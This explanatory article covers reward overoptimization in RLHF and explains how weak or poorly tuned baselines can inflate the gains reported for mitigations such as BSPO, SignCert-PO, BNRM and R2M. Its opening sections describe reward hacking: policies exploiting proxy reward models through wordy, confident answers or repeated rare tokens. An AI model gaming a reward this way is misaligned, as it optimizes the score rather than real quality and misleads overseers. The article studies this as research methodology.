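# Tuned baselines and the reported gains of methods against reward overoptimization

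## What is reward overoptimization, and what counts as a tuned baseline?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give responses that people prefer. People compare pairs of responses, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to earn high scores from the reward model. Those scores only approximate human judgment, and under enough training pressure the language model drifts toward responses that score well without being any better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the examples of wordy, confident answers that help no more than plain ones and repeated rare tokens that happen to raise the score.

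Reward overoptimization is the stage of training at which the reward model's score still rises while true quality falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimized model gets better at raising the score even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality.

Researchers have proposed many mitigations, or methods to reduce reward overoptimization, such as ensembles of reward models, corrections for length, new loss functions and new regularizers. The evidence for a mitigation is usually a comparison with a standard method, so it matters how the standard method works and which of its settings researchers had to choose.

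### Training on preferences

Developers begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate good example responses. The SFT model usually becomes the reference policy, the point from which researchers measure later drift. ("Policy" is the reinforcement learning term for a model that chooses outputs.)

Next they train the reward model, which takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number r(x, y). The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It makes the probability that a person prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ depend only on the gap between their scores:

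P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here σ is the logistic function. Equal scores give a preference probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%. The training loss is −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), averaged over the labelled pairs, so it falls as the reward model scores the chosen responses further above the rejected ones.

The last step is reinforcement learning, most often with proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO samples responses from the policy, scores them, and shifts the policy in small steps toward the ones that scored well. Developers subtract a penalty for drift, so the quantity PPO maximizes is

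R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the reference policy. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two, a measure of how far the policy has moved. The KL coefficient β sets the price of moving. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early version for language models, with β either constant or adjusted during training to hold the KL divergence near a target. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives two reasons for the penalty: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in its own training.

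The penalty is still the most popular regularizer in RLHF as of 2026, according to Lambert. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points to large runs that succeeded without it, but its examples come from training on reasoning, in one case with rule-based rewards instead of a learned reward model.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model altogether. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the penalized objective above has a known best solution:

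π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ] )

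DPO has no separate penalty term. Instead, its β determines how far the policy must move from the reference policy to reach a given implied reward. Suppose fitting the preference data requires the chosen response's implied reward to exceed the rejected one's by 1. With β = 1, the policy must raise the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by a factor of e, about 2.7, relative to the reference policy. With β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000. A smaller β therefore permits, and in fact requires, a larger move away from the reference policy.

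Best-of-n samples n responses to a prompt and returns the one the reward model scores highest, without training the policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is conventionally given as log n − (n − 1)/n, so a larger n means stronger optimization, much as a smaller β does in PPO or DPO.

### Seeing the gold score fall

Tracking true quality over a whole training run would take an enormous number of human judgments. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this with a synthetic test that most later work has copied. A reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold reward model, replaced the human labelers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized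 a policy against a proxy and scored the policy's responses with the gold model, which the policy was never trained against.

The typical plot has KL divergence along the bottom and two curves. The proxy score climbs all the way. The gold score climbs with it for a while, flattens and then falls. (Gao and colleagues also fitted formulas to the gold curve, and found that a KL penalty in their setup acted on it much like stopping early.)

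Other papers have varied this setup. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) used open models, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In some experiments it also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

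The rise and fall also appears with real people as judges. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers compared summaries from PPO policies trained at a range of β values with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences. The synthetic test makes quality easier to measure, but its gold model is itself a neural network, and Gao and colleagues warn that results might not transfer because reward models correlate with one another. The test also leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want.

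Many studies have no gold model and instead report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a strong language model, acting as judge, prefers the policy's response to a fixed comparison response. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold score to study DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. (Methods of this kind are called direct alignment algorithms.) They trained each with seven values of β at three model sizes and found the same hump, with win rates falling past some KL divergence.

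AI judges are usable, but changing one phrase in the prompt can change which method wins. In the DPO paper, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. GPT-4 preferred them in 54% when the prompt asked for conciseness as well as coverage, and in 47% when it did not. The paper attributes this difference to GPT-4 favoring longer, more repetitive summaries than people did under the simpler prompt. With the conciseness prompt, GPT-4 agreed with people on 67% of individual comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%). This is a reason to trust GPT-4 somewhat, but also a sign of how noisy human judgments are.

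### The settings of a tuned baseline

A baseline is the standard method that a mitigation has to beat, such as PPO with a KL penalty, DPO, or best-of-n with a single reward model. A baseline is tuned if someone has searched its important settings about as thoroughly as those of the new method. The important settings are listed below.

- The KL coefficient β, or n for best-of-n. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) treats the two as knobs for the same thing, the strength of optimization. Useful values of β span orders of magnitude. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a sweep over 0, 0.001, 0.005, 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.
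- The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the policy. Too low and the run ends before the method has reached its best; too high and training can become unstable or race past the peak.
- The number of training steps and the choice of checkpoint. With loose KL limits, Rafailov and colleagues found in their 2024 study, direct alignment algorithms did best after about a quarter of the data and then got worse. Anyone who scores only the final checkpoint of such a run measures the method well past its peak.
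- Batch size, the number of examples behind each update. It changes how noisy the updates are, and the best learning rate usually shifts with it.
- Reward clipping and normalization. Clipping caps extreme scores so that a few odd responses cannot dominate an update. Normalization fixes the scale of the scores, and the scale decides what β means: doubling every reward has the same effect on the objective as halving β.
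- Length handling. Reward models tend to overrate long responses, and so do some judges. A baseline may need a length penalty, and the evaluation may need a correction. In the 2020 summarization work, controlling for length took about 5 percentage points off the trained models' win rate against reference summaries.

These choices do not carry over safely from one project to the next. For the KL budget, Aouad and colleagues give a theoretical reason. In their model, the best attainable gain over the reference policy grows roughly as the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL budget and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. Once K is well past log M, more drift adds nothing and risks overoptimization, so a team with more preference data can let its policy move further. Their experiments support the part about data. They chose the best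 n separately for each reward model, and the peak gold score closely followed the square root of log M (R² of 0.992 with the smallest proxy, although plain log M fitted almost as well there, at 0.990). A β copied from a paper with a different dataset is therefore a default setting, even if it was carefully chosen for that paper. In the sweep over six values of β above, the researchers also retuned β when they changed how long the reward model trained.

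The search budget is the number of settings someone tries, or the compute they spend trying them. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, a good example of a serious search, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) swept at least six values of β and four learning rates for each direct alignment algorithm. A full grid of that size takes at least 24 runs per method for one model and dataset. PPO takes more compute to search. Fine-tuning the 6.7-billion-parameter summarization model of 2020 with reinforcement learning took about 320 GPU-days, and few groups would repeat a run like that 24 times for a baseline.

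The result of tuning also depends on the score used to choose the setting. In a synthetic test, researchers can choose the setting with the highest gold score, as Aouad and colleagues did with n. A developer with a real product has no gold score and must rely on human raters or an AI judge, so the setting chosen in a synthetic test can be better than any the developer would find.

### Three claims a paper can make

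"Our method reduces overoptimization" can mean at least three things, and the DPO paper happens to make all of them.

A better peak result means a higher best score over all the settings tried. On Reddit summaries, DPO won about 61% of GPT-4 comparisons with human-written summaries, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. Whether such a claim holds depends on how thoroughly each method's settings were searched.

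A better reward-KL frontier means higher true quality at a given KL divergence. Rafailov and colleagues drew the frontier from 22 training runs on a movie-review task where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. They trained PPO with four KL targets and DPO with four values of β, and scored every policy at intervals of 100 steps. DPO earned more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. Showing a better frontier is a stronger sort of claim, because a method that only stops the policy sooner moves along the old frontier without raising it. However, Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization, and they advise against using KL to compare different kinds of optimizer.

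A method is robust to its hyperparameters, or settings, if its results fall only slightly when those settings are not the best ones. Rafailov and colleagues wrote that DPO did well with almost no tuning, and that they had not meaningfully tuned its β on summarization. To show robustness, a paper has to report how results vary across settings, not only the best scores.

A method can have one of these advantages without the others. It might reach the old peak at a lower KL divergence, or over a wider range of β. Papers sometimes claim different advantages over different methods. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents its DPO variant, ε-DPO, as having a better peak than DPO and a better KL trade-off than TR-DPO, another variant. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards*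 (2026) describes one of its findings in terms of the trade-off between KL and gold reward, and is more tentative about the method's final reward.

The question is how much of the reported gains would remain if PPO, DPO or the plain KL penalty were tuned as carefully as the method meant to replace it. If a mitigation mostly limits how far the policy moves, a better β or an earlier checkpoint may work just as well. But a KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* argues that the policy still maximizes a wrong reward, only within a smaller region. A method that corrects the reward might therefore reach results that no amount of tuning can. Even if a tuned baseline matches a mitigation's best result, the mitigation may still reduce the tuning needed, though how useful that would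 be is an open question.

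## How can a weak baseline create an apparent gain?

A reported gain is the difference between two scores, so anything that lowers the baseline's score raises the gain, whether or not the new method is any good. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that when one algorithm gets a large tuning budget and another runs on its defaults, the comparison measures tuning effort as much as algorithm quality. Researchers studying mitigations for reward overoptimization can weaken a baseline in at least four ways: they may train it past its best point, search fewer settings for it, leave out or freeze a setting it needs, or pick its checkpoints by a less favorable rule. This can happen without bad faith, because people who develop a new method have to run it many times to get it working, while the baseline may get a single run.

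### Training the baseline past its peak

Gao and colleagues tested how the KL penalty affects the gold score. They trained a policy against a proxy, each with 1.2 billion parameters, under several penalty weights and plotted the gold score against KL divergence for each. The weight made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given KL divergence. A heavier penalty made the policy settle sooner, an effect they called "akin to early stopping". The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, which widened the gap between proxy and gold, so they set it to zero in all their other experiments.

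If this holds more widely, PPO with a KL penalty gives a range of possible baselines along one curve, and β and the length of the run determine the point on it. If β is too small, the policy ends up on the downward slope, and any new method that keeps it closer to the reference policy will look like an improvement.

Gao and colleagues say they saw some evidence that this result is particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly left PPO at its default settings. PPO also limits how far each update moves from the most recent policy, which indirectly slows the growth of KL divergence. They report that this limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit KL penalty, so some ways of slowing a policy's change may be better than others.

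A worked example shows how much the stopping point can matter. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score under reinforcement learning with the formula

R(d) = d (a − b ln d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the reference policy scores zero. (The paper calls the constants α and β. The letters a and b avoid confusion with the KL coefficient.) The constant a governs how steeply the score climbs, and b how strongly overoptimization reduces it. The peak comes at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the score equals b times d. The formula cannot be right very close to the reference policy, where its slope is infinite, but a variant without that flaw extrapolated much worse. Rafailov and colleagues found that the same formula fits the win rates of DPO, IPO and SLiC, though a plain quadratic in d fitted about as well. The hump is better established than its exact shape.

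With a = 1 and b = 0.3, which are invented values for illustration, the curve runs as follows.

| d | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 2.59 |
| 10.3 | 106 | 3.09 (peak) |
| 15 | 225 | 2.81 |
| 20 | 400 | 2.03 |

Suppose a mitigation reaches a gold score of 3.2. Against a PPO run that ended at d = 20, it is 58% better. Against the same run stopped at d = 10.3, it is about 3% better. Both figures are arithmetically correct, and a paper that prints only the larger one has mostly measured how long somebody left PPO running. (The percentages also depend on putting zero at the reference policy, since reward scores have no natural zero.)

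### Searching more settings for one method

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, describe a common practice in which researchers run a grid search for their new method and compare its best result with a baseline at one fixed group of settings. Even when researchers tune both methods, the new one can get a larger search because new methods often have extra settings. In their own experiments, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues tried five values of β for DPO. For SimPO, a relative of DPO that drops the reference policy, they tried 24 combinations of four β values and six values of a second setting, γ, the margin by which the chosen response must beat the rejected one.

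How much could 24 tries against 5 be worth by itself? Assume that the two methods are equally good, in the strict sense that every setting's score is an independent draw from the same normal distribution. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, give the formula needed. The best of n draws falls below some value v only if all n of them do, so

P(best of n ≤ v) = P(one draw ≤ v)ⁿ

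and the expected best follows from that distribution. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), a follow-up that analyzes their estimator, identifies this quantity as the expected value of the nth order statistic, the largest of the n draws. For a normal distribution, the expected best of 5 lies 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 24 lies 1.95 above it. The method with the larger grid therefore wins by about 0.8 standard deviations on average, with no real advantage at all. It wins 83% of the time, because each of the 29 runs is equally likely to be the top one and 24 of them belong to it. If win rates vary between settings with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the expected phantom gain is about 1.6 points.

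Trying the same extra settings for both methods does not remove the advantage of the larger grid. With four learning rates for each method, the comparison is 96 runs against 20. The expected gap falls only to about 0.6 standard deviations, and the method with the larger grid still gets the higher best score 83% of the time.

A baseline that gets no search fares much worse. Under the same assumptions, the best of 24 settings beats a single randomly drawn setting by 1.95 standard deviations on average. Most of that gain comes from the first few settings. Going from one to five adds 1.16 standard deviations, and the next 19 together add less than 0.8.

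These assumptions favor a large gap. Neighboring settings tend to give similar results, so 24 combinations may vary only as much as a handful of independent ones. If every pair of settings within a method has correlation ρ, the expected gap is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to about 0.55 standard deviations at ρ = 0.5 and 0.25 at ρ = 0.9. Scores also may not be normally distributed. If many settings score just below a common ceiling and the rest do far worse, a short search will probably find the ceiling too, and the gap nearly vanishes. A default is also not a random draw, because the usual β for DPO reflects a good deal of earlier tuning by other people, which a new method lacks.

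Dodge and colleagues give the last point as a reason why equal numbers of trials do not guarantee a fair comparison. Researchers know where to look for good settings of a familiar method, and the experience behind that knowledge is hard to count. They do conclude that if the method with the smaller budget wins, giving it more tries cannot overturn the result. If the method with the larger budget wins, the cause may be the method, the budget or both. A paper can use this deliberately by giving its baseline the larger budget.

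Scores vary between runs partly because some settings are better than others. A setting that won for this reason will do well again on a rerun, so its gain is real, but a similar search might have produced the same gain for the baseline. Scores also vary by luck, from the random seed or from noise in the judge, and a rerun of the winning setting will on average lose the part of the gain that came from luck.

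### Leaving out or freezing a setting

Sometimes the baseline lacks a device that the new method has built in. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a new safe-training method that beats PPO with no constraint on safety violations. That result is expected, and the stronger test is against PPO with a constraint added. Similarly, a mitigation that limits drift ought to beat PPO with β = 0, so the informative comparison is with PPO that has a tuned penalty. The missing device may also be something the paper hardly mentions, such as reward normalization. The textbook describes earlier work on policy-gradient methods, the family PPO belongs to, in which code-level details accounted for a substantial fraction of the apparent gains.

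Freezing a setting is harder to spot because using the same value for both methods looks fair. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) show the problem in a related area in *Learning Rate Matters*. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model efficiently by training small added matrices instead of all the weights. Many papers report variants that beat it, some by large margins. But when Lee and colleagues tuned nine variants and plain LoRA over a wide range of learning rates, the methods' best results were within 1–2% of one another. On one small model trained for mathematics, the top and bottom methods differed by only 0.84 percentage points.

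The methods' best learning rates differed by up to a factor of ten. In classical theory, the best rate is inversely proportional to the steepest curvature of the loss. Several of the variants begin training at a point where the curvature is much greater than it is for plain LoRA, so they need smaller steps. A shared learning rate therefore favors one method over another, and whoever picks it decides which method wins, perhaps without knowing. Lee and colleagues checked 64 earlier papers on LoRA variants and found that 46 reported results at a fixed learning rate. Only one tuned learning rate, batch size and rank (the size of the added matrices) together.

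*A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that many variants beat plain LoRA at low learning rates. One variant, for example, starts with gradients about 100 times larger than plain LoRA's, so it makes progress at a low rate while plain LoRA barely improves. Across a wide sweep of learning rates, the variants' gains frequently disappeared, and plain LoRA's best results were higher than those of most variants.

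In preference losses, β can cause the same problem as the learning rate. Ahrabian and colleagues searched β values from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO but from 1 to 2.5 for SimPO. SimPO needs a larger β because it divides each response's log-probability by the response's length, which makes the values far smaller in magnitude. Giving both methods β = 0.1 would therefore leave SimPO badly tuned. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* sensibly concludes that a fair comparison gives each algorithm a comparable opportunity to perform well, which does not require identical hyperparameters.

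### Picking checkpoints by gold score for one method

A training run produces many checkpoints, and in a synthetic test the researchers can score each of them with the gold model. If they report the new method's best checkpoint and the baseline's last, they can create an apparent gain even when the two runs are identical. On the invented curve above, a run that ends at d = 20 peaks at a score of 3.09 and finishes at 2.03, so this comparison would show a 53% gain between two copies of the same run.

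Real runs can follow this pattern, as the early peaks of loosely constrained direct alignment algorithms show. The choice distorts the comparison even when the true curve is flat. If five checkpoints are equally good and each measurement has independent noise, the highest of the five measurements will be too high by an average of 1.16 standard deviations of that noise.

Few papers explain how they chose which checkpoint to report. *DyJR* (2026), which proposes a method for training reasoning models, is an exception. It evaluated checkpoints every 80 steps on the same six benchmarks it reported, with no separate validation set, and acknowledges that this can introduce optimistic bias. But in every run of every method in that comparison, the best checkpoint was also the last one evaluated, at step 240, so choosing the best checkpoint did not favor any method there.

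Using the same stopping rule for both methods removes most of the unfairness, but stopping at the peak gold score still overstates how well both would perform. Selecting checkpoints with a different judge from the one that produces the final score gives a better estimate of either method's performance in practice.

### Comparing at the end of training or at equal KL

Many comparisons use the scores at the end of training. These hide where each run sits on its curve. Take a mitigation that moves the policy along exactly the same curve as PPO but at half the speed, so that it stands at d = 10 when PPO has reached d = 20. It scores 3.09 to PPO's 2.03. It looks 53% better, and yet stopping PPO halfway would have done the same. (Gao and colleagues found that without a penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so half the steps gives about half the d.)

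Comparing the two methods at equal KL divergence reveals this, because the gain drops to zero. But a comparison at a single KL divergence can also understate or exaggerate a real improvement, depending on which KL divergence the researchers choose. Suppose a mitigation makes the reward model harder to exploit, lowering b from 0.30 to 0.28 while a stays at 1. Its peak is then 3.66, which is 18% above the old peak. At d = 5 the advantage is only 6%. At d = 20 it is 59%, but nobody who could see the gold score would train that far with either method.

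The curves of two methods can also cross, so a comparison at a single KL divergence can show one method ahead without revealing that the order reverses at others. When Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO, the penalized model had higher length-corrected win rates but did worse than ordinary DPO at small KL divergences.

Policies with equal KL divergence also need not be equally optimized, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL divergence without changing the proxy or gold score. Because PPO increases KL divergence much faster than best-of-n does, an equal-KL comparison favors best-of-n at first. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead, PPO reached a higher peak gold score. Someone who wants the best final model would therefore choose PPO, unless the model must stay very close to the reference policy, in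 which case they would choose best-of-n.

Drawing both curves in full, each from a tuned method, and marking the peaks is more informative than reporting a single pair of numbers, but it takes more compute.

### Precedents in other fields

Poorly tuned baselines have already created apparent gains in other fields of machine learning. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, re-evaluated the LSTM, a recurrent network from the 1990s that newer designs had apparently overtaken. On a standard text collection, a published LSTM with 28 million parameters had a perplexity of 69.0 (lower is better), while the newer recurrent highway network had reached 65.4. Melis and colleagues tuned both with an automatic search, at 24 million parameters each. The highway network improved to 62.2 and the LSTM to 58.3, which reversed the ranking.

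The older method, the LSTM, had much more to gain from tuning. Melis and colleagues could not rule out that their setup favored LSTMs, but they thought it more likely that the highway network's inventors had already tuned it harder, which they call "nearly unavoidable during model development". They also retrained the winning settings with new seeds to check for luck. The selected models had beaten the reruns by roughly 0.4 points of perplexity, about one standard deviation, so luck could not explain a lead of nearly four points.

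*Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (Henderson, Islam and colleagues, 2017) showed how fragile baselines are in reinforcement learning. On Hopper, a simulated hopping robot, PPO scored 2,790 with a small policy network and 61 with a larger one. The learning rate and clipping stayed at values meant for the small network, and the larger network's updates moved the policy about 33 times as far in KL divergence. A researcher who had picked the larger network, perhaps because a new method needed it, would have concluded that PPO barely works.

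Henderson and colleagues also ran one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five. The groups' results differed significantly on a standard test (p = 0.0016). The researchers criticized papers that average a few runs or report only the best few out of many.

Dodge and colleagues responded to these complaints by proposing that papers report the expected best result as a function of the number of settings tried. In one of their examples, logistic regression beat a neural network when each had fewer than ten tries and lost when they had more, so either method could truthfully have been called better, depending on the number of tries. Of 50 papers they sampled from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% reported at least some of their best settings. Only 10% reported how many settings they had tried and 8% gave the ranges they had searched,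 so most readers could not have worked out whether a comparison was fair.

The latest cases come from reinforcement learning for reasoning. The reward there usually comes from checking an answer against a known solution, so these results provide little evidence about overoptimizing a learned reward model. But they involve the same kind of training and use recent models.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-evaluated published models under one standard procedure. On small mathematics tests, where one question can be worth 3 percentage points, the standard deviation of scores across random seeds was 5 to 15 points. For several 1.5-billion-parameter models, the improvement credited to reinforcement learning was within the starting model's random variation in score. Models trained from a base model instead of a distilled one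 gained more.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven widely shared papers and found that most had underreported the starting model's accuracy by using unsuitable prompts, sampling temperatures or ways of extracting the answer. These baselines were too weak even though they needed no training. In quite a few cases, the starting model, once properly evaluated, did better than the trained model.

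He, Qu and colleagues (2025) built a strong, simple baseline in *JustRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in a single stage with fixed settings for more than 4,000 steps. It averaged 54.9% on nine mathematics benchmarks, against 53.1% for a rival trained in nine stages with changing settings and about twice the compute. The researchers suggest that some added complexity solves problems that would disappear with a stable baseline and enough training. Because they compared finished models, the result does not show which parts of the rival's method were unnecessary.

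The most thorough of these investigations concerns methods that mix supervised and reinforcement learning in one stage, which several papers had reported to be better than supervised learning followed by reinforcement learning. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) traced much of that advantage to two bugs in popular training software. The larger bug made the optimizer discard all but the first part of each batch's gradients. It affected the supervised baselines but not the new methods, which ran on different software. Fixing both bugs raised the supervised model's average from 48.3 to 54.0. The two-stage recipe then scored 57.0 on the main mathematics benchmarks, 3.8 points above the best mixed method.

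SRFT, one of the mixed methods, owed almost three-quarters of its lead over supervised training to a poorly tuned baseline rather than a bug. Its paper trained the supervised baseline with one-tenth the learning rate and twice the batch size that other papers in the area used. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline at 48.3, then got 53.8 with the other papers' settings, which cut SRFT's margin from 7.6 points to 2.1.

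Even so, SRFT still led the corrected two-stage recipe on tests outside mathematics, by 62.5 to 59.9. Limozin and colleagues also took the mixed methods' scores from the original papers or reran the methods with their original settings, without retuning them. LUFFY, one of the methods they reran, scored 46.3, whereas its own paper had reported 50.1. The mixed methods might therefore do somewhat better if they were retuned too.

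## How much tuning did published papers give their baselines?

Readers can judge a baseline only if the researchers list the settings they tried. Four papers from 2025 and 2026 show how much these lists vary. Each proposes a mitigation and compares it with a standard method. The audit below records whether the researchers searched the baseline's KL coefficient, learning rate and stopping point, how many settings they tried for the new method, which score they used to pick the winner, and how the two methods compared in compute per run. Four papers are too few to show how common any practice is.

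### The four mitigations

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, assume that a reward model is reliable only on text like its training data. Their method, BSPO, gives the reward model a second output that predicts the next token in that data. If the policy picks a token to which this output gives a probability below 0.0001, BSPO assigns a very low value to continuing from there, whatever the reward model's score. They tested this assumption on responses from three PPO runs, each paired with the starting model's response to the same prompt. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 72–76% of pairs without such low-probability tokens, but on only 58–62% of pairs with them.

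SignCert-PO, the method in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds on Dr.GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of responses to each prompt. Dr.GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward. The result is the advantage, A, and its sign determines whether the policy makes the response more or less likely. SignCert-PO calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip that sign:

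Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

where h is the reward model's internal representation of the response and h̄ is the group's average representation. It then multiplies the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ. A response with Δ = 2ε keeps half its weight. One with Δ = ε/2 gets a weight of −1, so the policy moves in the opposite direction. The threshold ε adjusts itself so that a fixed share of each batch falls below it.

The other two methods change the reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong et al., 2026) describes each response with a list of non-negative factors, most of them near zero. The reward is a weighted sum of these factors, with the same weights for every response. A penalty with strength η keeps the factors and weights sparse, which should discourage the model from relying on incidental features such as length. In a test where the worse answers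 were deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123 for this model (BNRM) and 0.488 for an ordinary reward model.

In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) feed the policy's internal activations into the reward model and update a small part of the reward model after every training step. Their method, R2M, uses no new human labels. It treats the highest-scoring response in each group as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, so the reward model learns from its own rankings.

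| | BSPO | SignCert-PO | BNRM | R2M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline's KL coefficient | Not stated for the main runs; several values in a later comparison | Best of six on smaller models; one value on larger ones | Not stated for PPO | Not in the main text |
| Baseline's learning rate | One value; no search stated | One value for all methods | One value, lower than BNRM's; no search stated | Not in the main text |
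| Stopping point | Fixed; training curves shown | Fixed; one comparison with the baseline's peak | Fixed | Fixed |
| Settings tried for the new method | Four values of one setting, five of another | Six | Several values of η | Not in the main text |
| Score that picked the winner | Not stated | Gold win rate on the evaluation prompts | For η, average accuracy on four evaluation sets | Not in the main text |
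| Compute for one run, relative to the baseline | Negligible overhead, according to its developers | About equal | 1–8% more time to train the reward model | Slightly more |

### Was the KL coefficient searched?

Dai and colleagues' "Standard PPO" baseline has no KL penalty, so their separate baseline with a KL penalty is more informative. They do not state the penalty's coefficient in the main comparison, where BSPO reached the highest gold score with all three sizes of proxy model. In a later experiment they tried several coefficients, and the penalized runs began to overoptimize at smaller KL divergences than BSPO did. Readers cannot tell whether the main comparison used the best of these coefficients.

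It is also unclear whether BSPO had its own KL penalty. The published pseudocode includes one, on the grounds that the two methods are compatible, but the list of settings gives no value for it. Dai and colleagues say they ensured a fair comparison with the KL-only baseline.

On its smaller models, the SignCert-PO team tried six values of β for Dr.GRPO and six values of the share that sets ε for SignCert-PO. The team measured how often a gold reward model preferred each policy's summaries to human-written ones. With Pythia 1B, the rate was 60.0% for SignCert-PO and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, SignCert-PO showed no gain, at 66.0% against 66.9% for Dr.GRPO.

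On larger models, the team lacked the resources to search β and used a single value, but it reports no such exception for SignCert-PO's search. If the search alone produced the gains, they should be bigger on these models, but SignCert-PO led by 72.0% to 63.6% with Pythia 2.8B and by 91.2% to 89.9% with Qwen2.5 3B. The Qwen lead is smaller than the variation between random seeds.

Using the same β for R2M and its baseline would not ensure a fair comparison, because R2M also changes the rewards. One of its loss terms widens the gaps between scores within a group, and Huang and colleagues report that R2M gives higher rewards and lets the policy move further from the reference policy. A fixed KL penalty has less effect when rewards are larger, so the plain baseline might achieve some of R2M's gain with a smaller β.

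R2M's results with two algorithms partly test whether reward scale explains its advantage. RLOO compares each response's reward with the average of the others in its group, so stretching all the rewards makes the penalty relatively weaker. GRPO normally also divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels any stretching. If scale were the explanation, the gain should mostly disappear under GRPO. But on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark that corrects for length, R2M raised the win rate of a Llama 3 model by 6.1 percentage points under both algorithms. With a smaller Qwen model, the gains were 2.9 points under RLOO and 3.1 under GRPO. R2M probably does more than weaken the penalty, though these results do not show how either algorithm would do at its best β.

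Huang and colleagues also ran controls that remove one part of R2M at a time. In one, they updated only the reward model's final scoring layer and left out the policy's activations. Under RLOO, this raised the Llama model from 28.4% to 31.0%, compared with 34.5% for full R2M, so a bit over 40% of the gain was achieved without the activations. Controls like this show which part of a method matters at the chosen settings, but not whether the baseline would do better at other settings.

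### Different learning rates for the two sides

The papers report no search over the baseline's learning rate for any of the four main comparisons. SignCert-PO and the methods it was compared with all used 10⁻⁶, and BSPO's settings list 10⁻⁵ for the policy. As with the LoRA variants, a shared rate can favor the method whose best rate is closest to it.

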